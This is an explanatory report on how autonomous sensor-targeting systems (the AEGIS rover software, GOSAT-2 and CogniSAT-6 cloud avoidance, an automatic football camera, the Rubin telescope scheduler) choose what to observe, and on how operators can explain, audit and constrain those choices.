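# Explaining, auditing and constraining AI systems that choose what sensors observe

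## How an AI decides where to point a sensor

Telescopes, satellite cameras and the instruments on Mars rovers can each observe only a small part of what is within reach, so someone or something must choose which part. People used to make nearly all of these choices, usually by scheduling places and times in advance. AI systems now make many of them. Such a system picks a target, such as a patch of sky, a rock or a stretch of coast, points the instrument at it, and uses the resulting data to help pick the next target.

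The methods range from very simple to quite opaque. Some systems follow fixed rules, such as skipping any site that looks cloudy. Others add up weighted scores, solve a scheduling problem under constraints, or calculate which observation should reduce uncertainty the most. Some use a policy, which is a rule, often learned, that maps the information the system has to its next action. Others let a language model choose. Whatever the method, human operators remain responsible for the sensor. They include mission planners, observatory scientists, drone pilots and camera supervisors, and they may have to defend a choice that they did not make and learned of only afterwards.

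### Four sites and two pictures

In a hypothetical example, a satellite is about to cross a region with four targets and has time to image two of them on this pass. A target is any place, object or patch of sky that the sensor could observe. Site A is a suspected wildfire, site B is a farm whose owner has paid for a survey, site C is a harbour, and site D is a forest that no satellite has imaged for a year.

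The hard part of choosing two of the four sites is comparing them, because the reasons for observing each are so different. There are only six possible pairs. A fire would be urgent, but there may not be one. A contract covers the farm. Ships come and go in the harbour, so a picture of it soon goes out of date, and some people there may object to the picture. The reason to observe the forest is that nobody knows what has happened there lately. Any system that picks two sites has somehow weighed these considerations against each other, whether or not anyone wrote down how.

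### The sensing loop

The system first needs a list of possible targets. Some come from tasking, which means instructing a sensor to observe a given target; the farm got onto the list that way. Others come from a catalogue or from a look-ahead, which is a quick first view of the ground or sky that the sensor will reach next. This step deserves more scrutiny than it gets, because if a second fire is burning at a fifth site that nobody listed, no later step in the loop will get it photographed.

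Next the system values each target. *Dynamic Targeting of Satellite Observations Using Supplemental Geostationary Satellite Data* (Kangaslahti, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario from simulated satellite passes in which a picture of cloud scores 1 point, clear ground scores 10, and clear ground inside a listed target area scores 100. One clear picture of a listed target is therefore worth ten clear pictures of anywhere else. That ratio is a human judgement about what matters, and the software will apply it even if the people who set it only wanted a convenient round number.

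The system then chooses what to observe, under limits of time, energy, storage and movement. Kangaslahti and colleagues divide each pass into four-second slots and allow at most one picture per slot and 100 pictures per pass, a cap that stands in for limited storage and energy. A 30-minute pass has 450 slots, and the number of ways to choose 100 of them has more than 100 digits, even before choosing where to aim in each. The sensor must also be still when it takes a picture. At the assumed turning speeds, a 45-degree swing takes about 13 seconds, so the satellite loses three or more slots when it turns to a target far from the last one.

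The need to send data to the ground also limits what a satellite can observe. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) treats a request as scheduled only if the satellite can take the picture and send it to a ground station before its storage overflows. In the four-site case, the harbour might lose its place because the only time to photograph it falls after the last ground contact of the day. The scheduler is the software that weighs these factors and decides which requested observations to make and in what order.

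After the satellite observes, the system updates its record of how much storage remains, where the sensor points and, in more capable systems, what the picture showed. A second look at site A on the next pass becomes more valuable if the picture showed smoke, and less valuable if it clearly showed an unburnt hillside. The system then repeats the process with a new list.

Each picture uses up part of a budget, so a scheduler that plans ahead will sometimes skip a good target to save capacity for a better one later in the orbit. An operator who looks only at the skipped site will find nothing wrong with it, because the scheduler skipped it for the sake of the later target, perhaps based on a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

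The loop can run on the spacecraft or on the ground, where people check the plan before uploading it. Planning on the ground is easier to supervise but slow. Kacker (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy through Computer Vision and Onboard Planning*, points to the long lead time between scheduling a picture and taking it, during which conditions can change, for example because clouds move in or the fire moves. Choosing on board removes most of that delay, but it also removes the chance for a person to ask for a reason before the picture is taken.

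### Active perception

Researchers call this general activity active perception, meaning that an agent chooses what to observe, and how, when and where to observe it, for a purpose. The best-known early statement of the idea is *Active Perception* (1988), by the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy. She complained that most work on machine perception analysed whatever data arrived, whereas people move their heads, refocus their eyes and put on spectacles. As she put it, "We do not just see, we look." She treats active sensing as a control problem, in which the strategy for collecting data depends on how the system currently interprets the data it has.

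The word "active" can mislead readers, because engineers also use "active sensor" for a device such as radar that sends out a signal and measures the echo. Bajcsy (1989), in *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics*, separates the two meanings. An ordinary camera sends out nothing, but it takes part in active perception if something deliberately changes its settings or direction. She also argues that active perception goes beyond control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots. An active perceiver reacts to an interpretation ("that is probably smoke") instead of a raw reading, as a thermostat does. It also lacks a complete description of its own situation and uses models that mix numbers and symbols.

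*Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) gives a later, stricter definition, which reserves the name for an agent that "knows why it wishes to sense" and uses that reason to decide what to look at, how, when and from where. The "why" is the most restrictive part, since almost any machine with a sensor satisfies one of the others. It means an expectation that arises from the agent's current state and that only a further observation can test. The definition explicitly excludes fixed control loops specified in advance. A security camera that sweeps left and right on a timer therefore doesn't qualify, but it would if it turned to a doorway because the last frame suggested that someone was standing there.

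Most satellite schedulers meet the later definition's requirement, that a system know why it wishes to sense, only in a limited way. A rule that cancels pictures of cloudy ground fits the 1988 definition quite well, because the system interprets one image before deciding on another. It fits the later definition badly, because the reason for the rule never changes and the satellite did not come up with it. Kangaslahti and colleagues make a related distinction, saying that planners like theirs mostly try to collect as much value as they can from ground they have already glimpsed, and focus less on gathering information for its own sake. The stricter definition excludes many working systems that operators still have to answer for, but its emphasis on reasons is useful to them. An operator can look up a reason that a system stores explicitly, but someone has to reconstruct a reason that was never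 written down, as in many learned policies.

Active perception also differs from "attention" in a neural network because it determines which data the sensor collects. Attention is a calculation that gives more weight to some parts of an input than to others, such as certain words in a sentence or patches of an image. The computer already has the whole input, so the parts given less weight can still be examined later.

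Internal attention and active perception can work together. Bajcsy and colleagues imagine a robot making a Greek salad, with a program that recognises knives correctly nine times in ten. That is not reliable enough to act on alone, but the program's internal attention can suggest where a knife might be, and the robot can then use active perception, moving to look again from another side. A picture of the network's attention weights would show the operator which parts of the first image counted in the calculation, but not why the robot walked around the table instead of opening a drawer.

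### What nobody observed leaves no record

Suppose the satellite photographs the harbour and an image classifier labels a tanker as a pier. An analyst or a better classifier can correct the label later because the image still exists. If the satellite skips the harbour instead, there is no image to relabel, and photographing the harbour later won't capture the tanker if it has already sailed.

The first flight test of a cloud-avoiding satellite system worked this way. NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes how the satellite looked ahead along its path and, where it found cloud, cancelled the picture to save storage for another target. This is sensible, since clouds can block optical sensors as much as two-thirds of the time. But if the software mistakes snow or smoke for cloud, the satellite doesn't take the picture that would have exposed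 the mistake. The look-ahead image might expose it, if someone keeps that image. Another satellite may also have passed over, and a farm or a forest will usually still be there next week, but the first hour of a wildfire can't be photographed later.

The usual measures of success do not help much here, because they count only the observations the instrument returned. Kangaslahti and colleagues mention that intelligent targeting multiplied the number of clear-sky observations by 1.8 on TANSO-FTS-2, a Japanese greenhouse-gas instrument. That gain is useful, but it does not show what lay under the clouds, and cloudy regions are not a random sample of the Earth. A satellite could achieve a perfect cloud-free record by photographing only desert. Statisticians call the general problem selection bias, the error that arises because the data come only from what the system chose to observe.

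### What operators ask

Faced with a finished schedule, an operator has four questions.

1. Why this target?
2. Why not that one?
3. What would change the choice?
4. What did the system miss?

Khan builds a method around the first three questions, which come up constantly in ordinary operations. *EOS-Bench* (2026), a set of test problems for satellite scheduling, similarly notes that users may need to know why a scheduler accepted, delayed, reassigned or rejected a task. The first three questions can in principle be answered from the scores, limits and forecasts inside the computer, but the fourth, about what the system missed, depends on a fact about the forest.

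The question "Why this target?" is seldom complete. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, reports that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen, even when they don't mention the alternative. Someone who asks why Elizabeth opened the door might want to know why she didn't leave it shut, why she didn't open the window instead, or why Michael didn't open the door for her, and each question has a different answer. An answer to "why this and not that?" is called a contrastive explanation, and the survey calls the alternative the questioner had in mind the foil. For the satellite, the answer to "why the fire and not the farm?" might be that the fire was more urgent, while the answer to "why the fire and not the harbour?" might be that a ground contact was missing. Contrastive questions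 are also easier to answer, because the explanation only has to include the causes that differ between the two cases.

The answer to the third question is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have had to differ for the choice to change. For example, the satellite would have photographed the harbour if one more ground station had been available that evening. A counterfactual is easily confused with the foil, which is the option the operator expected the system to choose. In this example, the foil is the harbour, and the extra ground station is part of the counterfactual. A counterfactual is most useful when it names something the operator can change. It may be true that the satellite would have photographed the harbour if the harbour had been 300 kilometres further north, but this doesn't help an operator who can't move the harbour.

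Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the choice. An explanation can read well without being faithful. Khan's definition is stricter and easier to test, because it requires every claim in the explanation to match something a person can verify in the scheduler's own constraints and decisions. In one of his examples of failure, the explanation gives full storage as the cause when the actual cause is a missing downlink, the contact needed to send data to the ground. In the four-site case, an operator who believed this explanation would delete old files to make room and run the scheduler again, and the harbour would still be off the list. The risk is greatest with a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after the decision by something other than the deciding process. Such an explanation may be right, but the way it is produced doesn't guarantee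 that.

Explaining a choice means giving the operator the reasons that produced it, in a form they can check. Auditing a system means examining its choices afterwards, usually many of them together, and comparing what it observed with what it passed over. Answering the fourth question requires an audit, and generally some observations that the system did not choose. Constraining a system means setting limits on where it may point a sensor before it chooses. An operator who never wants the camera pointed at the harbour should set such a limit rather than rely on explanations of why the system pointed it there.

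### In use by late 2026

By late 2026 systems that choose their own targets were routine in a few places and experimental in many more. On Mars, software called AEGIS had picked 596 targets for the Curiosity rover and 293 for Perseverance by 11 May 2026, by NASA JPL's count. Japan's space agency was steering TANSO-FTS-2 around clouds in regular operations, according to Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft*. In Chile the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, which uses an automatic scheduler, began a ten-year sky survey on 29 June 2026, and its *Survey Progress* page links to nightly reports that compare the telescope's actual visits with the predicted ones. Earth satellites that look, decide and turn within a single pass were at an earlier stage. JPL's cloud-avoiding system, Dynamic Targeting, first flew in July 2025, and operational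 science use was still a goal. In November 2026 SatNews was still reporting onboard scheduling for watching the seas as a demonstration, in *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026). A project called FAME aims to link more than 50 spacecraft that task one another, and Byrne (2026), in *Ubotica and Open Cosmos collaborate with NASA JPL*, gave summer 2026 as the expected start for the first six. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect the approach to become common on future missions, but hardware may slow its adoption. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) cautions that sensors able to turn quickly are rare, which leaves many spacecraft unsuited to it.

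## Rovers, satellites and cameras that detect, rank and point

The simplest systems that choose their own targets combine a detector with a fixed rule. The detector is software that finds candidates in an image, such as rocks, patches of clear ground or a football. The rule picks one of them, for example the palest rock or the least cloudy strip of land, and the instrument turns to it. These systems don't learn from their choices, and they plan only one observation ahead. They aim laser instruments on two Mars rovers and a spectrometer on a Japanese climate satellite, and have produced years of results. They are the easiest to explain because an operator can trace each choice through a few steps.

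### How AEGIS picks a rock

Mission staff usually send a Mars rover its commands once per sol, the Martian day. After a drive, the rover often has hours of usable light and power left, but nobody on Earth has yet been able to choose a rock at its new location. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*, explain that operators need images taken after the drive to aim SuperCam, the laser instrument on the Perseverance rover. Those images normally reach them only in time for the next plan. AEGIS, the target-picking software on Curiosity and Perseverance, lets the rovers choose targets without waiting for that plan.

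SuperCam's laser must be aimed precisely. It turns a speck of rock into glowing plasma, and the light shows what the rock contains. Each speck is 1 to 2 millimetres across, the rock is typically 2 to 7 metres away, and a full set of measurements covers only a few centimetres. If the laser fired in a fixed direction after every drive, it would often hit soil.

AEGIS begins with a picture from the navigation cameras on the rover's mast. Operators choose beforehand where the cameras point. Because the cameras work as a pair, like human eyes, the software can estimate the distance to each object.

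Next, a program called Rockster looks for rocks. According to the engineering magazine Tech Briefs, it first measures how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Rockster marks edges where the change is sharpest and follows them to get partial outlines. It then groups these pieces and fills the gaps to make closed shapes. *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets* (Emspak, 2017) quotes Raymond Francis, who led the deployment on Curiosity: "If you find edges that close into a loop you've found an object". He added that on Mars, the object is usually a rock.

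The software then measures each outlined object, including its size, shape, average brightness and distance. It discards candidates that would be unsafe to aim at or are otherwise unsuitable, such as those that are too small or beyond the laser's range. It ranks the rest by how closely each resembles an ideal the science team has set, according to *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018). Finally, AEGIS marks the centre of the top-ranked candidate, and the rover points the instrument there.

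To see how the filters and the ranking interact, suppose the team prefers pale rock, the laser reaches 7 metres, and a candidate must be at least 5 centimetres wide to fit the whole pattern of laser points.

| Candidate | Brightness (0 to 255) | Width | Distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale bedrock | 180 | 30 cm | 4 m | Ranks first |
| Dark loose rock | 90 | 15 cm | 3 m | Ranks second |
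| Pale pebble | 200 | 2 cm | 3 m | Fails the size filter |
| Distant pale slab | 190 | 40 cm | 9 m | Fails the distance filter |

The bedrock wins even though the pebble and the slab are both paler, because neither of them reaches the ranking stage.

The team calls these settings a scene profile. Operators can change it for every run to suit new terrain or a new scientific question, but Francis and Estlin's colleagues on Perseverance have found that one robust profile can serve for long periods. Their default favours pale outcrop (rock still where it formed), since outcrop is usually paler than the loose material around it. People therefore make most of the judgements in AEGIS, well before the rover arrives at the scene.

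AEGIS has a second mode in which people choose the target and the software only corrects the aim. NASA JPL puts the usual pointing uncertainty at about 2 milliradians, or 1 centimetre at 5 metres, but some of the mineral veins that interest geologists are less than half a centimetre wide. In this mode, AEGIS takes a close-up of the intended spot, finds the vein and shifts the aim onto it. Francis and Estlin called this "pointing insurance" and reported in 2018 that it had improved the aim in every run.

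All of this runs on a 133-megahertz processor, far slower than an ordinary phone's. A full search takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes, and the time grows almost in proportion to the number of candidates.

### What AEGIS has delivered

In its first year on Curiosity, AEGIS hit the material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected from blind pointing. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports this result for the last 2.5 kilometres of driving, over ground the rover had not explored before. ChemCam is Curiosity's laser instrument and the predecessor of SuperCam.

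The 93% figure measures how reliably AEGIS found the kind of target it was set to find. According to Emspak, the target at the time was bedrock of the Murray formation, a mudstone outcrop that lakes may have laid down, to be sampled after each drive. The figure doesn't measure whether a geologist looking at the same picture would have preferred another patch of bedrock, or something other than bedrock. The 24% figure is an estimate of what blind pointing would have achieved, so the gap between the two numbers depends partly on how accurate that estimate is.

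The result held up over AEGIS's first four years of use on Curiosity. According to NASA JPL, AEGIS hit preferred material more than 86% of the time, against less than 20% for blind pointing. It hit rock of any kind more than 90% of the time, against less than 40% for blind pointing. ChemCam averaged 311 laser shots per sol after the software came into use, up from 255.

Perseverance has depended on AEGIS most when driving far and fast. Over 83 sols in 2024, the rover covered 2.44 kilometres between Bunsen Peak and Bright Angel, and driving took up much of the time that people would have used to choose targets. Francis and colleagues report that the team included AEGIS in 45 of its 48 plans. SuperCam measured 112 targets with its laser in that period, and AEGIS chose half of them while people chose the rest. In 12 of the plans, AEGIS chose every target. AEGIS had chosen 170 targets on Perseverance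 by September 2024 and 293 by May 2026.

Some of these targets turned out to be important. A target AEGIS chose on Curiosity's sol 1612 had the highest chlorine concentration ChemCam had ever measured, and one it chose on Perseverance's sol 910 gave the first detection of silica-rich material from an ancient hydrothermal system in Jezero crater. AEGIS ranks rocks only by their appearance and location, not by their chlorine or silica content. It contributed to these finds by letting the rovers measure more rocks, at places where they would otherwise have been idle.

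The targets AEGIS picks also influence what the team does next. If AEGIS has already measured one of three kinds of rock at a stop, the team can use its own observations on the other two. In one case described by NASA JPL, AEGIS data showed that the local rock lacked the chemistry the team was looking for, so the rover drove on without taking time to sample it.

### Soil, shadows and the Sun

AEGIS has also made picks that a geologist would not have made. On Curiosity, the software sometimes treated a rock's shadow as part of the rock. Rockster outlines rocks by following sharp changes in brightness, and the border between a shadow and sunlit sand is often sharper than the border between the rock and its shadow, so the outline can easily close around both. The later measurements then make the rock appear larger and darker than it is, and the centre of the outline, where the instrument will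 aim, lies closer to the shadow than the rock's real centre does.

On Perseverance, the software has sometimes picked soil. Francis and colleagues trace this to scenes with no outcrop and only a few loose rocks that are small, dark or in shadow. In these scenes, Rockster may outline some of the pale soil between the rocks. The default profile ranks pale targets higher, so it places the soil above the rocks. In the made-up scene above, if the bedrock were missing and Rockster had outlined a patch of soil with a brightness of 150, the soil would rank above the dark loose rock.

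A small minority of the software's picks are soil. These seem to be more common where the soil is rough, probably because rough ground has more edges that can close into a loop. They can still be useful, since the science team sometimes measures soil on purpose. But an operator who saw only the final choice might conclude that the software can't tell soil from rock and try to fix the detector, when changing the profile for that terrain could work just as well.

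In the strangest case, Perseverance made no observation because its software rejected every possible target. The rover had chosen its own route on a drive and stopped on a slope, which tilted its cameras upwards. They faced west, with the Sun in the frame. Rockster found very few objects in the glare, and the software could not estimate the distance to any of them with enough confidence, so the filters removed them all.

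The operators fixed the problem by choosing a different direction for the picture on later sols of that drive campaign, so that the cameras would normally face away from the west. They didn't need to change the detector, the filters or the profile. The cause was a combination of the route, the slope and the time of day, which nobody could have seen by examining the software alone.

### Avoiding clouds on GOSAT-2

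The satellite GOSAT-2 uses the same arrangement to avoid cloud. Its TANSO-FTS-2 instrument measures greenhouse gases by analysing sunlight reflected from a circle of ground about 10 kilometres across. According to *Greenhouse gases Observing SATellite 2 (GOSAT-2)* (Imasu, Matsunaga and colleagues, 2023), any cloud in the circle, however small, makes the measurement invalid. The satellite therefore takes a colour picture of an area 50 by 30 kilometres around each planned point. If the software finds cloud there, a mirror shifts the aim to a clear patch nearby. The next measurement starts about 650 milliseconds after the previous one ends, and cloud detection takes about 50 of those milliseconds.

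With so little time, the detector has to be crude. Suto, Kataoka and colleagues (2021), in their account of the instrument's first year in orbit, print the whole algorithm. It takes the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which run from 0 to 255, and calculates three numbers:

- S, the highest of the three values
- M, the lowest of the three values
- V = 255 × (S − M) / S, which is low for greys and whites and high for strong colours

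A pixel counts as cloud if it is fairly bright and nearly colourless (S above 73 and V below 16), is bright in all three colours (M above 83), or passes a separate test for a slight blue tint. A pixel with M below 60 counts as clear regardless of these tests.

This is easy to check by hand. A white cloud with values of 205, 200 and 198 and a concrete roof with values of 150, 148 and 145 both have a V of about 9, so both count as cloud. Thin cloud over a dark lake, with values of 55, 56 and 59, counts as clear because its lowest value is below 60.

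Those invented pixels match the errors that Suto and colleagues found in orbit. The detector tends to miss cloud over dark surfaces such as lakes and to report too much cloud over bright ones such as concrete buildings. In one example, the instrument turned away from a bright city and towards dark ocean. This is a poor choice for a greenhouse-gas sensor because water reflects too little short-wave infrared light for this kind of measurement, unless it catches the glint of the Sun, as Nassar, MacDonald and colleagues (2023) point out in *Intelligent pointing increases the fraction of cloud-free CO2 and CH4 observations*. A tendency to turn away from bright cities is also a problem because the satellite's planned targets include megacity emissions.

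The operators have switched off cloud avoidance over the sites they use to check the instrument's accuracy and over other sites that users specify. Suto and colleagues suggest adjusting the thresholds region by region.

The benefit is still large. The 1.8-fold gain over fixed pointing mentioned earlier is for all land, and regional gains ranged from 1.6-fold in the Amazon to 2.1-fold in south-east Asia. Nassar and colleagues explain that the mirror can help only when the area within reach is partly cloudy, because there is no better place to aim when the sky is completely clear or overcast.

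Suto and colleagues measured that gain with the same detector that steers the instrument. They counted an observation as clear if the detector marked no more than 1% of the camera pixels in the measured circle as cloudy. If the instrument swung from a sunlit city to a cloudy lake, the detector could score that as an improvement. The true factor may be close to 1.8, but confirming it requires cloud data from a different instrument. Researchers were still assessing the camera's cloud estimates in May 2026, when Hirose and Saitoh presented *Evaluation of cloud coverage estimation within GOSAT-2/TANSO-FTS-2 FOV* (2026). Its keywords include the imager on Himawari-8, a Japanese weather satellite. TANSO-FTS-2 was still operating in early 2026. Slides from CEOS, an international committee of agencies that run Earth-observing satellites, track its sensitivity up to 27 February of that year.

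### Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6

GOSAT-2 checks a place just before measuring it. JPL's Dynamic Targeting looks much further ahead, which leaves time for a more sophisticated detector. It flew on CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite whose single camera takes both the look-ahead image and the main picture. The satellite tilts forward by 40 to 50 degrees, photographs the ground it is approaching, and swings back to take the main picture as it passes over. At an altitude of 500 kilometres, it has 60 to 90 seconds for the whole sequence.

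The satellite spends most of that time turning. To save some of it, the satellite starts to swing back while its computer is still processing the look-ahead image. Reading out the image was another bottleneck because it can normally take minutes, so the team reduced the amount of data the camera had to transfer. In *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) allow just six seconds for the four-step analysis.

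1. A neural network labels each pixel of the look-ahead image as cloud or clear, which produces a map called a cloud mask.
2. The software divides the mask into strips that run along the satellite's direction of travel and averages the cloud in each one. The two-dimensional mask becomes a single row of numbers from left to right.
3. It slides a window as wide as the main picture along that row and finds the position with the least cloud.
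4. It looks up that position in a table, which gives the roll angle, meaning how far the satellite should tilt to the left or right.

Suppose the row has eight strips, with cloud fractions of 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, and the main picture is three strips wide. The window totals are 1.5, 0.9, 0.4, 1.0, 1.7 and 2.1. The satellite will tilt towards the third, fourth and fifth strips, which have the lowest total, 0.4. If an operator asks why it did not aim one strip further left, the answer is that the total there was 0.9.

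The averaging step discards how the cloud is distributed within each strip. A strip with a cloud fraction of 0.2 might have thin scattered cloud all along it, or one solid cloud over the spot that the main picture will cover. The row of numbers is the same in both cases, so an operator has to check the mask to tell them apart.

People on the ground calculate the table of roll angles before each pass, and the table has to allow for the Earth's rotation. At the equator the ground moves east at about 465 metres per second, so in 90 seconds it can shift by almost 42 kilometres. If the satellite aimed at the position where it had seen clear ground, it could photograph a different place. The team built the correction into the table because tilting the look-ahead camera sideways to compensate would have distorted the image further.

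The flights took place between July and September 2025. By 29 August the satellite had made eight test runs, including one over Brazil and one over the Democratic Republic of Congo. The runs showed that a satellite could look, decide and turn within one pass, even though it was not designed to do so. Eight runs are too few to show how often this gives a clearer picture than pointing straight down would have.

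The early tests also had a problem with colour. The camera records its colour bands one after another, and at a steep forward angle the bands don't line up, so red, green and blue pixels that should show the same spot on the ground show slightly different spots. This misalignment affected the first cloud detectors, which used several bands together. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) report in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* that for the flights they switched to a detector that uses a single broad band, which avoids the problem. As a longer-term fix, they were testing a model that predicts the misalignment at each angle and reverses it. They also concluded that a 45-degree look-ahead was feasible, which would give a less distorted image and leave less time for the clouds to change.

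### The linesman's head

On 24 October 2020, an automatic camera filming a football match in Scotland kept turning from the ball to a linesman's bald head. Inverness Caledonian Thistle were playing Ayr United, and supporters were watching a live stream because pandemic rules barred them from the stadium. The Pixellot camera had no human operator. According to the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*, its program was supposed to follow the light-coloured ball, and the sun was shining on the linesman's head. Viewers missed some of the play, including the build-up to Ayr's goal.

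Accounts differ on how serious the camera's tracking faults were. The league acknowledged "a few brief instances of wandering cameras", while one fan complained of seeing the ball for only half the match. STV News' *Camera confuses linesman's bald head for ball during match* (2020) describes the tracking of the head as intermittent and quotes Pixellot as saying it was aware of the problem and working on an improvement for the next game. The club had promoted the system's "AI, ball-tracking technology" earlier that month (NDTV, 2020), and called the faults teething problems.

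The detector probably reported a ball where there was a head, and the rule then worked as intended. Pixellot's quoted statement doesn't confirm this or give any cause. The camera would wander in the same way if the detector gave both objects a high score and the rule switched to whichever was higher at that moment, or if the detector lost the ball for a few seconds and found only the head. These faults need different repairs. A recording of the stream isn't enough to distinguish between them, but the detector's score for each object in each frame could be.

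The fans suggested remedies such as giving the linesman a hat or putting a camera on the other side of the ground, away from the glare. Both would change what the detector receives. A filter could also help, for example by ignoring anything beyond the touchline, where linesmen run. But the camera would then lose the real ball whenever it went out of play, so the operators would have to decide which error was worse.

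People noticed this failure quickly because they knew what the camera was meant to show. More than 1,600 people had tuned in to watch the ball, and many of them could have told from the players' movements that it was elsewhere. A security camera that turns towards anything resembling a person, or a drone that follows a car, could make the same mistake. If the security camera turned towards a swaying coat while someone climbed the fence behind the camera, the recording would show the coat but not the climber.

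### Replaying a pick

Because these systems work in separate stages, an operator can explain a pick by rerunning the stages and checking each output. The first output that looks wrong shows where to search for the cause.

The AEGIS team can draw the system's choices on the rover's own picture. Images published with the first-year results, which Emspak reproduces, show rejected candidates outlined in blue and surviving ones in red, with the top choice shaded green and the second orange. These markings give operators a contrastive explanation for any rock in the picture, because they show why it wasn't chosen over another. If a rock has no outline, Rockster didn't find it. A blue outline means it failed a filter, and a red outline without shading means it ranked below the top two.

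Counterfactuals are almost as easy to get. The operator changes one setting and runs the software again to see whether the choice changes. In the made-up scene, if the minimum width were lowered from 5 centimetres to 2, the pale pebble would be included and would rank above the bedrock. The operator therefore gets a specific number to change and can test its effect directly.

An explanation produced by replaying a decision comes after the fact, but it comes from the same process that made the decision, so it is much more likely to be faithful than one that someone composes from the result. A replay requires the original image, settings and software version. GOSAT-2 does not record its cloud decisions in orbit, so Suto and colleagues reconstructed them by running the same algorithm on the camera images after they reached the ground. This works because the rule is fixed and the images survive.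 If an operator later changed the thresholds and kept no record of the old ones, a replay would produce a convincing account of a decision that the satellite never made.

Sometimes a replay shows that every stage worked correctly. When AEGIS picks soil, for example, Rockster has outlined a real patch of ground, the filters have correctly let it through, and the ranking has correctly preferred the paler candidate. The selection went wrong because the profile was meant for outcrop and the site has none. Replaying the stages still helps because it rules out a malfunction, but someone has to recognise that the instructions did not suit the terrain.

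A replay also cannot recover what was outside the picture. AEGIS considers only rocks in the direction its operators chose for the cameras. If the best outcrop at a stop was behind the rover, every stage of the replay will look correct even though none of them includes the outcrop.

### When the detector itself is opaque

How fully a decision can be explained depends on the detector. On GOSAT-2, an operator can fully explain why a pixel of lake cloud counted as clear: its lowest colour value was 55, below the limit of 60. Rockster is more complicated, but an engineer can still display the edges it found and see where they closed into a loop.

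CogniSAT-6 detects cloud with a convolutional neural network, a type of program that learns to recognise patterns in images from many labelled examples. If the network labels a snowfield as cloud, the operator can see the error in the mask and trace its exact effect through the averages and the window to the roll angle. But the mask doesn't show why the network chose that label, which may have determined where the satellite pointed. Nobody wrote a rule for what counts as cloud, so the network contains no threshold that an engineer could read and adjust.

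This is less of an obstacle when the fault is outside the network. The CogniSAT-6 team solved their colour problem without working out how the network reached its outputs, because they could see that the bands in its input were misaligned. If the input is sound and the label is still wrong, they have to test the network. They can gather other images of snow, count how often it makes the same mistake, and retrain it if the rate is too high. They would then know how far to trust the detector over snow, but not why it failed on that particular hillside.

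A detector that is easy to understand is not necessarily better. GOSAT-2's thresholds are fully open to inspection but still misclassify concrete as cloud, and a network trained on enough pictures of cities might well make fewer such errors. Mission operators have to weigh the errors against how easily they can explain them. If they choose the network, they can still turn off automatic pointing over places where tests show it goes wrong, an option Suto and colleagues raise for GOSAT-2.

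## Weighted scores in telescope scheduling

AEGIS can rank its candidates against a single ideal because they are all rocks in one picture. A telescope scheduler has to compare candidates that are less alike. One patch of sky may be overdue for a visit, another may be high overhead where the view is clearest, and a third may take the telescope only a few seconds to reach. One solution is to score every candidate on each consideration, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results. The telescope then points at the candidate with the highest total.

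The same method works for the four satellite sites. Suppose the operators rate each site from 0 to 1 on three features, with weights of 0.5 for priority, 0.3 for the chance of clear sky, and 0.2 for the time since the last look.

| Site | Priority | Clear sky | Time since last look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, suspected wildfire | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| B, farm | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 |
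| C, harbour | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| D, forest | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.54 |

The satellite photographs the farm and the harbour. The suspected fire has the highest priority of the four and misses out by 0.01.

Because the total is a sum, anyone can split that gap into its parts. Compared with the harbour, the fire scores 0.10 higher for priority, 0.09 lower for cloud and 0.02 lower for time since the last look. These add up to the whole difference, so this contrastive explanation includes everything the scheduler calculated.

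The counterfactual is that the fire would have been chosen over the harbour if its chance of clear sky had been above about 0.43, instead of 0.40. Without its cloud term the fire scores 0.13 less than the harbour, at 0.47, and 0.13 divided by the cloud term's weight of 0.3 is about 0.43. Few operators would trust a cloud forecast to within three percentage points, so they might well overrule this choice.

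### The Rubin Observatory's scheduler

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory makes this kind of choice about 1,000 times a night. Its ten-year survey, the Legacy Survey of Space and Time (LSST), calls for about two million observations. *Scheduling the LSST*, by Jones, Yoachim and colleagues, describes a scheduler that can evaluate about 1,500 candidate pointings across the visible sky before it picks the next one.

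*A Framework for Telescope Schedulers* (Naghib, Yoachim and colleagues, 2018) describes the original design. Many telescopes at the time followed sequences that astronomers had written by hand. Such a sequence may be feasible but not the best use of the night, and it can't adjust when clouds move in. The new scheduler had to recover immediately from any interruption, so its designers made each decision depend only on the current state of the telescope and sky.

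A complete description of that state would have to include every earlier visit, and the number of possible histories is far too large to store. The designers condensed it into seven features for each combination of a field (a patch of sky) and a colour filter:

- the time the telescope needs to get there, including any filter change
- the number of visits so far that night
- the time since the last of those visits
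- the time left before the field sets or something hides it
- the depth of the existing images, meaning how faint an object they can show
- the depth that a new image would have now
- the field's distance from the meridian, the north–south line where stars are at their highest

Formulas called basis functions turn these features into five costs, Φ₁ to Φ₅. Each cost has a weight, θ₁ to θ₅, and the scheduler picks the available field and filter with the lowest value of

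θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + θ₃Φ₃ + θ₄Φ₄ + θ₅Φ₅

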